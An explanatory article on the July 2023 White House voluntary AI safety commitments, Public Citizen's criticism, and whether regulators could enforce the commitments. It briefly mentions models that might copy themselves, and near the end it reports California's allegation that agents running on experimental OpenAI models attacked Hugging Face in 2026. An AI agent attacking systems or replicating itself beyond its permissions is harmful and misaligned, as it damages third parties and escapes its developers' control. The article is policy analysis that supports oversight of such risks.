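# Public Citizen and the White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023

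## What the seven companies promised

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced at the White House that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. The signers were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three younger firms: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Inflection, a startup. The commitments concern generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Congress was still a long way from passing laws on the technology, and the administration wanted measures that companies could start on at once.

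Public Citizen, a US non-profit consumer advocacy group, says voluntary promises cannot replace binding federal rules. Ralph Nader founded the group in 1971, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Public Citizen*. It says it has 1 million members and supporters, and it takes no government or corporate money. Its staff monitor and lobby Congress, petition regulatory agencies, sue the government and publish research. Robert Weissman was its president in 2023, and the group now lists him and Lisa Gilbert as co-presidents.

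The value of the commitments depends on their wording, and the White House published two versions on the same day. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) contains the full text, a cover page followed by eight numbered commitments. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) is a fact sheet that condenses each commitment to a few sentences and in several places makes it sound broader than it is. Reporters worked from the fact sheet. That day's Associated Press story, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), quoted the fact sheet's line about testing by independent experts.

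### Safety

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The companies committed to do this with their own staff and with outsiders, in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. That is as firm as the document gets. The detail underneath is a little softer, since what the companies undertook was to develop a red-teaming "regime", drawing on independent experts, for every major public release of a new model within the document's scope. They agreed to give "significant attention" to five matters:

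- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or acquire;
- what it can do for hackers;
- what happens when it uses tools or controls physical systems;
- whether it can copy itself;
- bias and discrimination.

They also promised more research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions) and on making models harder to misuse.

The fact sheet puts testing before release, and the cover page of the full document describes a duty to test products before the public gets them, but the numbered commitment does not specify when testing must happen. It also does not require a company to act on the results, so a company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking this commitment. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that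 nothing connects the results to the decision to release. The companies did not say whether senior managers must see the findings before that decision, or whether outside experts would test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one that might still change.

The commitment on information sharing is worded more weakly, since the companies would only "work toward" it. Each agreed to establish or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Anyone can check whether a company has joined a forum, but membership doesn't guarantee that it shares anything, because the forum merely "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies would engage with governments, civil society and academics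 "as appropriate". In the fact sheet, all this becomes an unqualified commitment to share information. Ee and O'Brien recount that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders.

### Security

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The companies promised to "invest" in protecting their unreleased weights. "Invest" alone would commit them only to spending some unstated sum, but the detailed terms are the strictest in the document. The companies "will treat" the weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a program to detect insider threats and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

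Each company sets its own standard for this protection, however. Its insider threat program has to be consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards those badly has not promised to guard its weights well. The commitment is about theft and leaks, but a company may also publish its weights on purpose, so that anyone can download and modify the model. Meta had already done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signers had not. In the fact sheet, the companies agree that weights should be released only when intended and after considering the security risks. Ee and O'Brien listed the lack of any detail on how to make that decision among the announcement's notable omissions.

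The companies also committed to reward outsiders who find weaknesses. They could set up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of problems such as unsafe behavior, or add their AI systems to the bug bounty programs they already ran. The promise is concrete, because it is possible to check whether a program exists, and inexpensive for a firm that already has one to extend. It doesn't require the companies to fix the problems people report, although the fact sheet refers to flaws being "found and fixed quickly".

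### Trust

Half of the eight commitments come under this heading, and they vary a great deal in firmness.

The companies agreed to "develop and deploy" ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. These could be watermarks (signals embedded in the content), provenance data (a record of where a file came from) or both. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Companies would also build tools for checking whether a particular piece of content came from their own system. The commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants and content that is readily distinguishable from reality. It also exempts all text, although the fact sheet refers simply to "content". Ee and O'Brien pointed out that this leaves AI-written disinformation uncovered, but acknowledged that text might have been excluded because it is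 technically difficult to watermark. The commitment covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one, so any system released before then is not covered.

The commitment on public reporting is firmer. The companies "commit to publish" a report for each significant new public release within scope. A report "should include" the safety evaluations, important limits on performance, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing of its fitness for deployment. It includes findings about dangerous capabilities only as far as the company judges it responsible to disclose them. Outsiders depend heavily on this commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it is the only one of the eight under which companies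 agreed to make information public.

The commitments after that are worded more loosely. The companies would "prioritize" research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy, and they "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks proactively. They named no budget, headcount or result. In the fact sheet they also commit to rolling out AI that mitigates bias and discrimination, a commitment that does not appear in the full text.

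The last commitment is to develop and deploy advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and to support education and training for students and workers. Because a company has only to "support" this work, it is hard to see how an AI company could break the promise.

### Which models, for how long, and who checks

A clause near the top of the document limits most of the concrete promises. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. So none of the models already on the market on 21 July 2023 was covered. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments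 from Seven Leading Companies*, Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on AI rules, also interpreted the commitments as applying to the next generation of models.

The limit applies to red-teaming, the protection of weights, bounties, labeling and public reports, but not to information sharing, research on societal risks or the work on great challenges. Apart from the duty to join a forum, the commitments without the limit were the least demanding. The White House also didn't say how to measure "overall more powerful" or who would do it. Read literally, the clause would let a signer whose best model trailed GPT-4 release one new model after another without red-teaming or reporting on any of them.

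Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

For the September round, the administration rewrote the scope clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced. This closes the gap for developers behind the frontier, though a company can still release a model somewhat weaker than its flagship without being bound by the terms. The new text is looser in other respects, since companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant" to a model's capabilities and use, and both red-teaming and information sharing now have to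 be consistent with a company's contractual obligations.

The companies "intend" the promises to stay in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause does not specify whose regulations, so a signer might argue that a state or foreign law had released it. No federal law has released the signers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described Congress in September 2026 as still at an impasse, with President Donald Trump opposed to federal legislation. On a natural reading, the 2023 commitments therefore still stand, but a company could easily let a stated intention lapse quietly. Anthropic took the commitments off its website in early 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), and its co-founder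 Jack Clark then said that the company still meant to honor them.

O'Brien and Miller reported on the first day that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance terms, though the firm thought the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that broke a public promise. The companies were to begin "immediately", but the document sets no deadlines for finishing and no standard for deciding whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own, using excerpts from the text, to score the signers.

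A White House can ask companies for more than the July 2023 commitments without a new law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a new voluntary accord, also nonbinding, under which companies are to hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. In December 2026 the administration and the companies added deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including the end of that month for hiring the auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

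### How the White House presented them

Biden spoke for about six minutes, with leaders of the seven companies in the room. In the White House transcript, he calls the commitments "real" and "concrete". His summary, like the fact sheet, credits the companies with more than the text of the commitments does. He spoke of companies making sure their technology is safe before releasing it, and of labeling content that is "altered or AI-generated", but the companies had agreed to mark only audio and visual output from their own systems.

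President Biden called the commitments "a promising step" and said that managing the risks of AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised to take executive action within weeks and to work with both parties on legislation. He cited social media as an example of the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards. The cover page of the White House document describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The administration was already drafting an executive order and had consulted 20 other countries about the commitments.

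The companies treated the text as their own. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints it in full and quotes Anna Makanju, then the company's vice president of global affairs, as saying that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to policymakers' discussion of new laws. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went beyond the pledge the same day by backing a licensing regime for highly capable models. Neither the administration nor these two companies claimed in July 2023 that voluntary promises made regulation unnecessary.

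## What Public Citizen said in 2023, and whether the promises were adequate

Public Citizen appears to have issued no statement on the July 2023 commitments when the White House announced them. Its list of its work on the big technology companies shows nothing between a 13 July petition about AI fakes in election advertising and comments dated 2 August. That September, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, mentioned the commitments in an article about a Public Citizen report on chatbots, but only to say that experts had welcomed them and wanted lawmakers to go further. The article quoted nobody from Public Citizen about the commitments. So it would be wrong to report that the group called them inadequate or unenforceable that summer.

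Other advocacy groups did react. On the day of the announcement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) thanked the administration and added that "voluntary commitments are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". It wanted enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. Accountable Tech, another critic of the large platforms, was warmer. In its *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), its director, Nicole Gill, applauded the White House and called security testing, watermarks and public reporting important first steps. Consumer Watchdog, which is separate from Public Citizen, was the harshest of the three. In *The White House AI Guidelines*, Kloczko (2023) wrote that without a law or an executive order, the pledge amounted to telling powerful companies "Yea, we trust you."

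Judging by its record, Public Citizen's position was closest to EPIC's. Robert Weissman called a White House announcement in May 2023 "a useful step forward". In October, in Public Citizen's *Biden’s New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, he called the president's order vital but "only a first step". A July statement would probably have followed the same pattern, though this is a guess based on the May and October statements.

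### The group's position on either side of July

The fullest account of Public Citizen's thinking is *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt 2023), a report published on 18 April 2023, three months before the commitments. *Sorry in Advance!* catalogs the harms of generative AI under five headings: democracy, consumers, inequality, workers' rights and the environment. Claypool and Hunt credited OpenAI and other companies with "good faith" in testing their own systems and working with academics to find and reduce some of the dangers, but judged this self-regulation insufficient and the pace of release too fast. They asked for a pause until government safeguards were in place.

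Their main reason was that history gives no grounds for thinking corporations can regulate away the known risks, since many of those risks come from the pursuit of profit and would exist whatever the technology. They cited no historical cases there, but two examples from earlier in the report partly support the claim. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 from the public, citing misinformation and bias, yet by 2023 it was releasing far stronger models with no sign of slowing down. And three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI stopped using people's queries for training by default, but Claypool and Hunt pointed out that this policy was voluntary and the company could change it again. The second example is also some evidence against their claim, because OpenAI made that change in response to criticism and legal challenges, without any new AI law.

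Public Citizen objected to relying on promises alone. Its *Invitation* to a conference on 27 April described the harms as "too serious to depend solely on self-regulatory approaches". A week later, on 4 May, the chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which signed the July commitments, were at the White House. The administration wanted companies to evaluate publicly whether they were following its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding set of principles from 2022. In Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*, Weissman credited the administration with securing promises to do so, then asked for legislation.

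Weissman's next long statement, *Comments to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, is the one closest in time to the July commitments. Listed on 2 August, it answers questions from a working group on generative AI and democracy. It doesn't mention the commitments, though several of its recommendations overlap with them. The omission may not mean much, since the most recent document in the footnotes dates from 19 July, two days before the announcement, and he may have written most of the text by then. His newsletter article that autumn, *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do* (Weissman, 2023), doesn't mention the commitments either. It describes an opportunity to establish "norms, standards and laws" and reports on the group's petitions, research and planned campaigns.

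Across these documents the group made five main demands:

- **A deployment moratorium.** On 4 May Weissman asked Biden to call for, and Congress to pass, a halt on releasing new generative AI until a "robust regulatory framework" existed. By August he was asking for a pause on development as well, while conceding that nobody was likely to agree to one.
- **The AI Bill of Rights as law.** Its principles include protection from unsafe systems, discrimination by algorithms and abusive data practices, notice when an automated system is making a decision, and access to a human alternative.
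- **Licenses for large models.**
- **Labels on all AI-generated content**, text included.
- **A ban on deepfakes in elections.** Deepfakes are AI-made recordings or images that pass for real. Weissman called this the most urgent reform. The group had petitioned the Federal Election Commission to act under its existing powers, but those don't extend to super PACs and other outside groups, so a complete ban needed Congress.

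Compared with the April report, the July commitments have large gaps. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted that the pledge left out jobs, competition, the environment and copyright. Claypool and Hunt had covered all four. They had also covered discrimination and privacy, on which the companies promised mostly research. The commitments are most specific about weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, whereas Claypool and Hunt had set aside the more speculative threats to concentrate on harms that were already happening or easy to foresee.

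The commitments could be worth having even though they dealt with priorities other than Public Citizen's, and by the autumn Weissman himself was warning that AI could make it easier to design bioweapons. But the July text did little to address the problems the group had documented.

### The competition argument

The 4 May statement also contains Weissman's best argument against leaving matters to the companies. He said that the companies and their top developers are well aware of the risks but are caught up in an arms race in which "each believes themselves unable to slow down". He concluded that it makes no sense for the public to sit by and hope that things work out.

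He left several steps unstated. The following is a reconstruction, in which only the first premise and the belief in the second are his own words in paraphrase:

1. The companies know that generative AI carries serious risks.
2. Each believes it cannot slow down, because rivals would overtake it.
3. So no company will slow down alone, even if it would like to.
4. A rule that applied to all of them would remove the penalty for slowing down.
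5. The companies cannot bind one another to such a rule, so the government has to do it.

Claypool and Hunt supply some evidence for the first two steps. OpenAI acknowledged serious risks in its own research when it released GPT-4. On the race, they recount that Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within 24 hours in 2016, and that Facebook took down its science chatbot, Galactica, after three days. They suggest that such mishaps may have convinced the large companies that these tools weren't ready for the public. If this account is right, the companies held back only until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then hurried to catch up.

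The fifth step is much easier to doubt. In the July commitments, eleven weeks after Weissman's statement, seven rival companies publicly made the same promises at the same time. A joint pledge like this might do the job of a rule.

Whether the promises were adequate depends on what kind of race the companies are in. Perhaps each would take more care if it could trust the others to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a public pledge could do much to solve it by giving the companies confidence in each other. But they may instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does best by rushing, no matter what its rivals do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone took care. In that case a pledge changes little unless companies face consequences for breaking it. Weissman's wording fits both games, and the companies' behavior doesn't settle which one they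 are in. Microsoft supported licensing on the day of the announcement, but a firm in either game might do that to bind its rivals along with itself.

Even in the friendlier case, the companies need to see what the others are doing. A rival can check whether a company has published a safety report or opened a bounty program, but it can't easily tell how hard the company's red team tried or who has access to the model weights. Critics raised this problem in the weeks after the announcement. EPIC's *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* noted that the White House had given no method for holding the companies accountable. Linda Griffin of Mozilla wrote in Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* that without penalties or a watchdog, the promise of safety was a "handshake agreement" that somebody would very likely break.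 Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but also wanted oversight and enforcement.

The July pledge also has a more basic flaw as a solution to the race, because no company promised to slow down. The seven companies agreed to testing, reporting and security measures, but not to delay a release or hold back a model that failed its tests, so they could keep every promise and still race as before. The pledge therefore doesn't answer Weissman's argument, which was about the speed of deployment. It is a partial answer on testing and security, where its value depends on whether anyone can check that the companies are keeping their promises.

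The argument does not fully justify a moratorium, however. Claypool and Hunt counted Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies in the race. A federal halt on deployment could keep everyone's new models off the American market, but it would not stop Chinese firms from releasing models elsewhere, so American companies could still fear being overtaken. Weissman accepted in August that managing AI would require international agreements, but the ones he proposed then concerned deepfakes and unlabeled propaganda and would not have affected the pace of development.

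### Labeling

Of Public Citizen's demands, labeling comes closest to something the companies promised. In August Weissman's overarching recommendation was that all AI-generated video, imagery, audio and text should carry a label, both by law and as an industry norm. The July commitment covers only audio and visual content, not text.

The obvious difference is that the commitment doesn't cover text. This matters a good deal to the group's case, because Weissman worried about AI that can produce endless nonrepetitive posts and whole websites of misinformation. The difficulty of watermarking text is a weaker excuse for leaving out the prominent disclosure he asked for, since anyone can put the words "AI-generated" at the top of an article, though they are just as easy to delete.

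Unlike a visible label, a watermark may be invisible, so a viewer has to be suspicious enough to use the companies' checking tools. Weissman advised against encouraging the public to look for AI manipulation. He thought this would further erode social trust, and that most people would lose the ability to tell the difference as the technology improved. He did want companies to agree on a way of recording where content came from, but as "a complement to, not a substitute for" a visible label. The companies promised what he considered the complement, but not the visible label itself.

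His proposal would also bind the people who publish AI content, such as campaigns and advertisers, while the July commitments apply only to the companies that build the systems. A law has a clear advantage over a pledge here, because developers can't make promises on behalf of their customers.

Weissman admitted that people would get around a labeling law, and that those making deceptive content would be the most eager to do so. But he argued that most people and businesses respect "the law and established norms", so it was better to set the expectation early and deal with enforcement later. This position is reasonable, but it conflicts slightly with distrust of self-regulation. If norms can change behavior before anyone enforces them, then a public promise from the seven companies that make the leading tools is worth something too. He seems to have accepted this, since he asked the companies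 to label every output themselves without waiting for Congress.

### Licensing

No July commitment corresponds to the demand for licenses. In August Weissman devoted two sentences to licensing, saying that it would allow "upstream controls" on the companies that operate powerful models. Public Citizen gave much more detail in a separate, undated list of recommendations. The list repeats several of his August sentences, so it probably comes from around the same time. Under this plan Congress would create a new AI agency with at least 2,500 full-time employees. The agency could require a license before a company trained or deployed a large language model, and it could revoke licenses and impose large civil fines. It would not displace state enforcement, and people harmed by a company's violations could sue for compensation.

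The commitments leave the decision to release a model with the company that built it. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that companies had to report risks but needed no outside approval before a release. Outside experts might help with the testing, but they could not block a release as a licensing agency could. If the worry is that competition pushes companies to release models too early, the lack of outside approval is the most important gap, and better wording of the eight promises would not have closed it.

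But Public Citizen's plan doesn't specify what a company would have to show to get a license. A deployment license could, for example, require passing a set of safety tests, although in 2023 there was little agreement on which tests to use or what score to require. Requirements for a training license are harder to set, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the agency would have to judge the company's plans and precautions. The July commitments were at least specific enough for companies to start on right away.

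### The case for starting with promises

Supporters of the voluntary approach mainly argued that it could be put in place quickly. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the commitments an example of "soft law", meaning standards that guide behavior without legal force. They argued that soft law suited a fast-developing technology like AI because it "can be created and refined much faster" than legislation. They added that leading companies could contribute their knowledge and that the government could oversee the most advanced models without hindering innovation.

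The claim about speed proved correct. The White House rewrote the scope clause within two months and closed the gap for companies behind the frontier. Congress rarely amends a statute that quickly. Being easy to revise is an advantage in soft law as long as the people revising it want to strengthen it. But the same rewrite also loosened other terms, and that took only an agreement between the administration and the companies.

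Castro and Omaar also went further than the White House. Biden had presented the commitments as a start, with new laws to follow. Castro and Omaar wanted the administration to persuade its allies, above all the European Union, to follow its example and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the EU's proposed AI Act. Nonnecke's *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) defended the commitments while acknowledging that it was easy to call them too weak, too vague and too late, given that the EU was about to make the same goals a legal duty. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, disagreed with Castro and Omaar about what should come next. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he called the promises a valuable first step that must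 lead to binding regulation.

Public Citizen's answer to the argument from speed was the moratorium. If companies could release nothing new until the rules existed, slow lawmaking would delay their products, and the public would only have to wait for the benefits. Weissman thought this drawback small next to the risks, many of which "may not be remediable". Without a moratorium, the public bears the risk of whatever companies release while Congress works. Much of the disagreement between Weissman and the advocates of soft law is about who should bear the consequences of delay.

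But Weissman had also conceded that a moratorium was unlikely, and without one his position is weaker than it looks. In July 2023 the administration could not produce a federal licensing law, so it could either get promises from seven companies or wait. Castro and Omaar were right for that period, and nothing in Weissman's statements suggests he would have turned the promises down.

The interval has lasted more than three years. Duball reported in September 2026 that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework for the major developers, after six companies signed the Trump administration's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as a path toward a self-regulation standard.

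## Whether the commitments could be enforced

People may call a promise unenforceable because the document sets no penalty for breaking it, because no law requires the promised conduct, or because regulators and courts have no way to act against a company that breaks it. The July 2023 commitments contained no penalty, and no federal law required companies to red-team their models or publish safety reports. It is harder to say whether a regulator could still have acted on a breach.

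It was clear at the time that the commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them. The law firm WilmerHale's commentary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), concluded that they "lack any enforcement mechanism", though it called them the administration's most serious step yet toward regulating AI. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said that the administration would ask Congress for authority to hold companies accountable and to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring". In July 2023, Axios reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the commitments "insufficient without new laws", and added that earlier promises of self-regulation had led to bills dying in Congress. If that pattern held for AI, the commitments would make binding rules less likely.

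### Broken promises as deception

The best reply to the claim that the commitments were unenforceable came from another law firm, Kelley Drye, on 25 July. Its post, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), conceded that the commitments had "wiggle room" and were no substitute for legislation. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even a voluntary one, because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The states have almost identical powers under their own consumer protection laws. Kelley Drye said of the commitments that the FTC "can find ways to enforce them, and probably will".

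The FTC (1983) set out the legal test in its *Policy Statement on Deception*. A company deceives consumers if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. Failing to perform promised services can count.
2. The statement would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC considers the overall impression, and accurate small print may not rescue a false headline.
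3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes this for express claims, and also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material.

The FTC does not have to find a customer who was fooled, but it generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously.

Kelley Drye cited as precedents the many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, two programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Companies joined voluntarily, but the FTC says it enforces the promises they make when they join. In June 2014, for example, it finalized settlements with 14 companies that had falsely claimed to participate in Safe Harbor, including BitTorrent and three National Football League teams (FTC 2014).

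These cases support the principle, but they are weaker support for applying it to AI. Hogan Lovells' *FTC Settles Actions Against Twelve Companies for Improperly Representing Safe Harbor Certification* explains that the companies in the first batch said they held an active certification when they didn't, a false statement about the present that anyone could check against a public list. The precedent would fit an AI company that falsely claimed to have signed the July commitments. It applies less closely to a signer that breaks a promise about its future conduct. The closer precedents for that are the settlements with Google in 2011 and with Facebook and Myspace in 2012, in which the Safe Harbor charges stemmed from alleged privacy violations, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site.

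The sanctions in these cases were also mild. The 2014 settlements prohibited the companies from misrepresenting their participation in such programs again, and the FTC's announcement mentions no payment. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it, as it did with Google, which paid $22.5 million in 2012. So an AI company that broke a July promise might at first face little more than an order to stop misleading people.

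### A precise promise and a vague one

Suppose a company promises on its website that outside experts will test every model covered by the commitments before release. A year later, with the promise still posted, it releases a model more powerful than anything on the market that no outsider has tested.

The FTC would have a good case. The statement is express, and the company's conduct has made it false. A reasonable customer would take it to mean that someone outside the company had examined the model. The claim is about safety, so the FTC would presume that it matters to customers. Admitting the omission in a safety report after people had signed up would not necessarily help the company, because under the policy statement there can be a violation even when the buyer later learns the truth.

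The actual July text would give the company more room to argue, because the promise to test before release is not in the numbered commitment but in the White House's fact sheet, whose wording CNAS (2023) repeated. The FTC would have to show that the company had adopted this broader promise as its own. Kelley Drye argued that senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, that several companies had then promoted them on their own websites, and that the FTC would consider what they meant to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". The FTC later took a similarly broad view of promises to customers, telling companies that sell access to AI models that they must keep them "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. The company could still dispute whether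 its model was "overall more powerful" than the frontier.

If the same company promised to "prioritize research on societal risks", as all seven did, and then assigned two people to the work, the case would probably fail at the first condition. The company would have done some research, and the promise sets no budget or staffing level that could prove "prioritize" false. Considering the promise's overall impression wouldn't help much, since a reasonable consumer would expect only that the company takes the subject seriously. It would also be harder to believe that the promise affected anyone's choice of chatbot, even if the FTC started by presuming it did. The agency would have a real case only in an extreme situation, such as a company that shut down all its research on societal risks but kept advertising it.

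Deception law works best against the companies that promise the most. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a client to replace "will test" with "aims to test" to reduce the client's legal risk.

A company can also withdraw a promise for the future. If it announces that it will no longer arrange outside testing, it hasn't misled customers on that point when they choose its next model. Obligations from the period when the promise was in force are harder to escape. In a Privacy Shield settlement, the FTC required EmpiriStat to keep protecting the data it had collected while in the program, or else return or delete it. Deleting a promise from a website without comment is riskier than withdrawing it openly, since people may still be relying on what they read there. When Anthropic removed the commitments from its site in 2025, Jack Clark's statement that the company would still honor them arguably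 renewed the promise.

### What regulators have done

More than three years later, neither the FTC nor any state appears to have brought a case over the July 2023 commitments. Kelley Drye's prediction has so far not come true for the commitments themselves, but governments have relied heavily on the legal theory behind it.

Under the Trump administration, the FTC at first largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. It also reopened and set aside its own final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could generate detailed product reviews. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that restates the deception test and confirms that AI products are not exempt, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains.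 Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), noted that the agency would not treat a wrong answer from an AI system as deceptive in itself, but might act against a company that misrepresented how likely wrong answers were.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating the companies by the end of September. Two weeks later, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Although an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, these documents would let investigators compare what the companies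 told customers with what they did, and could reveal things outsiders can't see, such as whether anyone tested a model before its release.

The states have gone further. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that attorneys general from eight states sued the company in October. Texas sued later that month, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a requirement that a court-appointed expert approve OpenAI's new models, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). No signer offered anything like that in July 2023. If Texas wins, a law against misleading customers will have led to something close to the outside control over releases that Public Citizen wanted a licensing agency to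 have, though for only one company.

California's suit, filed in November, comes closest to the hypothetical about testing. It concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies.

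The states still have to prove these allegations, but they show why the July 2023 commitments might make poor evidence. Prosecutors can quote advertisements and safety pages that are more recent, more specific and addressed directly to customers. The red-teaming promise also concerned public releases, whereas California's complaint is about models that OpenAI was still testing.

### What binding rules add

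Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 turned a few of the promises into legal duties. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover training activities, the protection of model weights and red-teaming results. Until the department set another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to some biological models above a lower threshold. The reports went to the government, not the public, and a bad red-teaming result did not prevent a company from releasing a model.

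In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Binding rules can be less durable than promises. The order lasted less than 15 months, and on paper the July commitments have outlived it. A statute is harder to undo because repealing it takes a vote of the legislature.

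California passed the first such statute for frontier developers. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

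If the company in the hypothetical had put its promise of outside testing in its SB 53 framework, California wouldn't need to show that anyone was likely to be misled, because breaking the framework is itself a violation. The company would also have to disclose, in its report on the model, how far outside evaluators were involved. The company could still weaken the framework, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, and it couldn't abandon the framework altogether.

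SB 53 still lets companies largely write their own standards, as they did under the July commitments. It covers catastrophic risks, so it does little about discrimination or labeling. Its penalty is also small for a company like OpenAI, which Texas values at over $1.4 trillion in its lawsuit.

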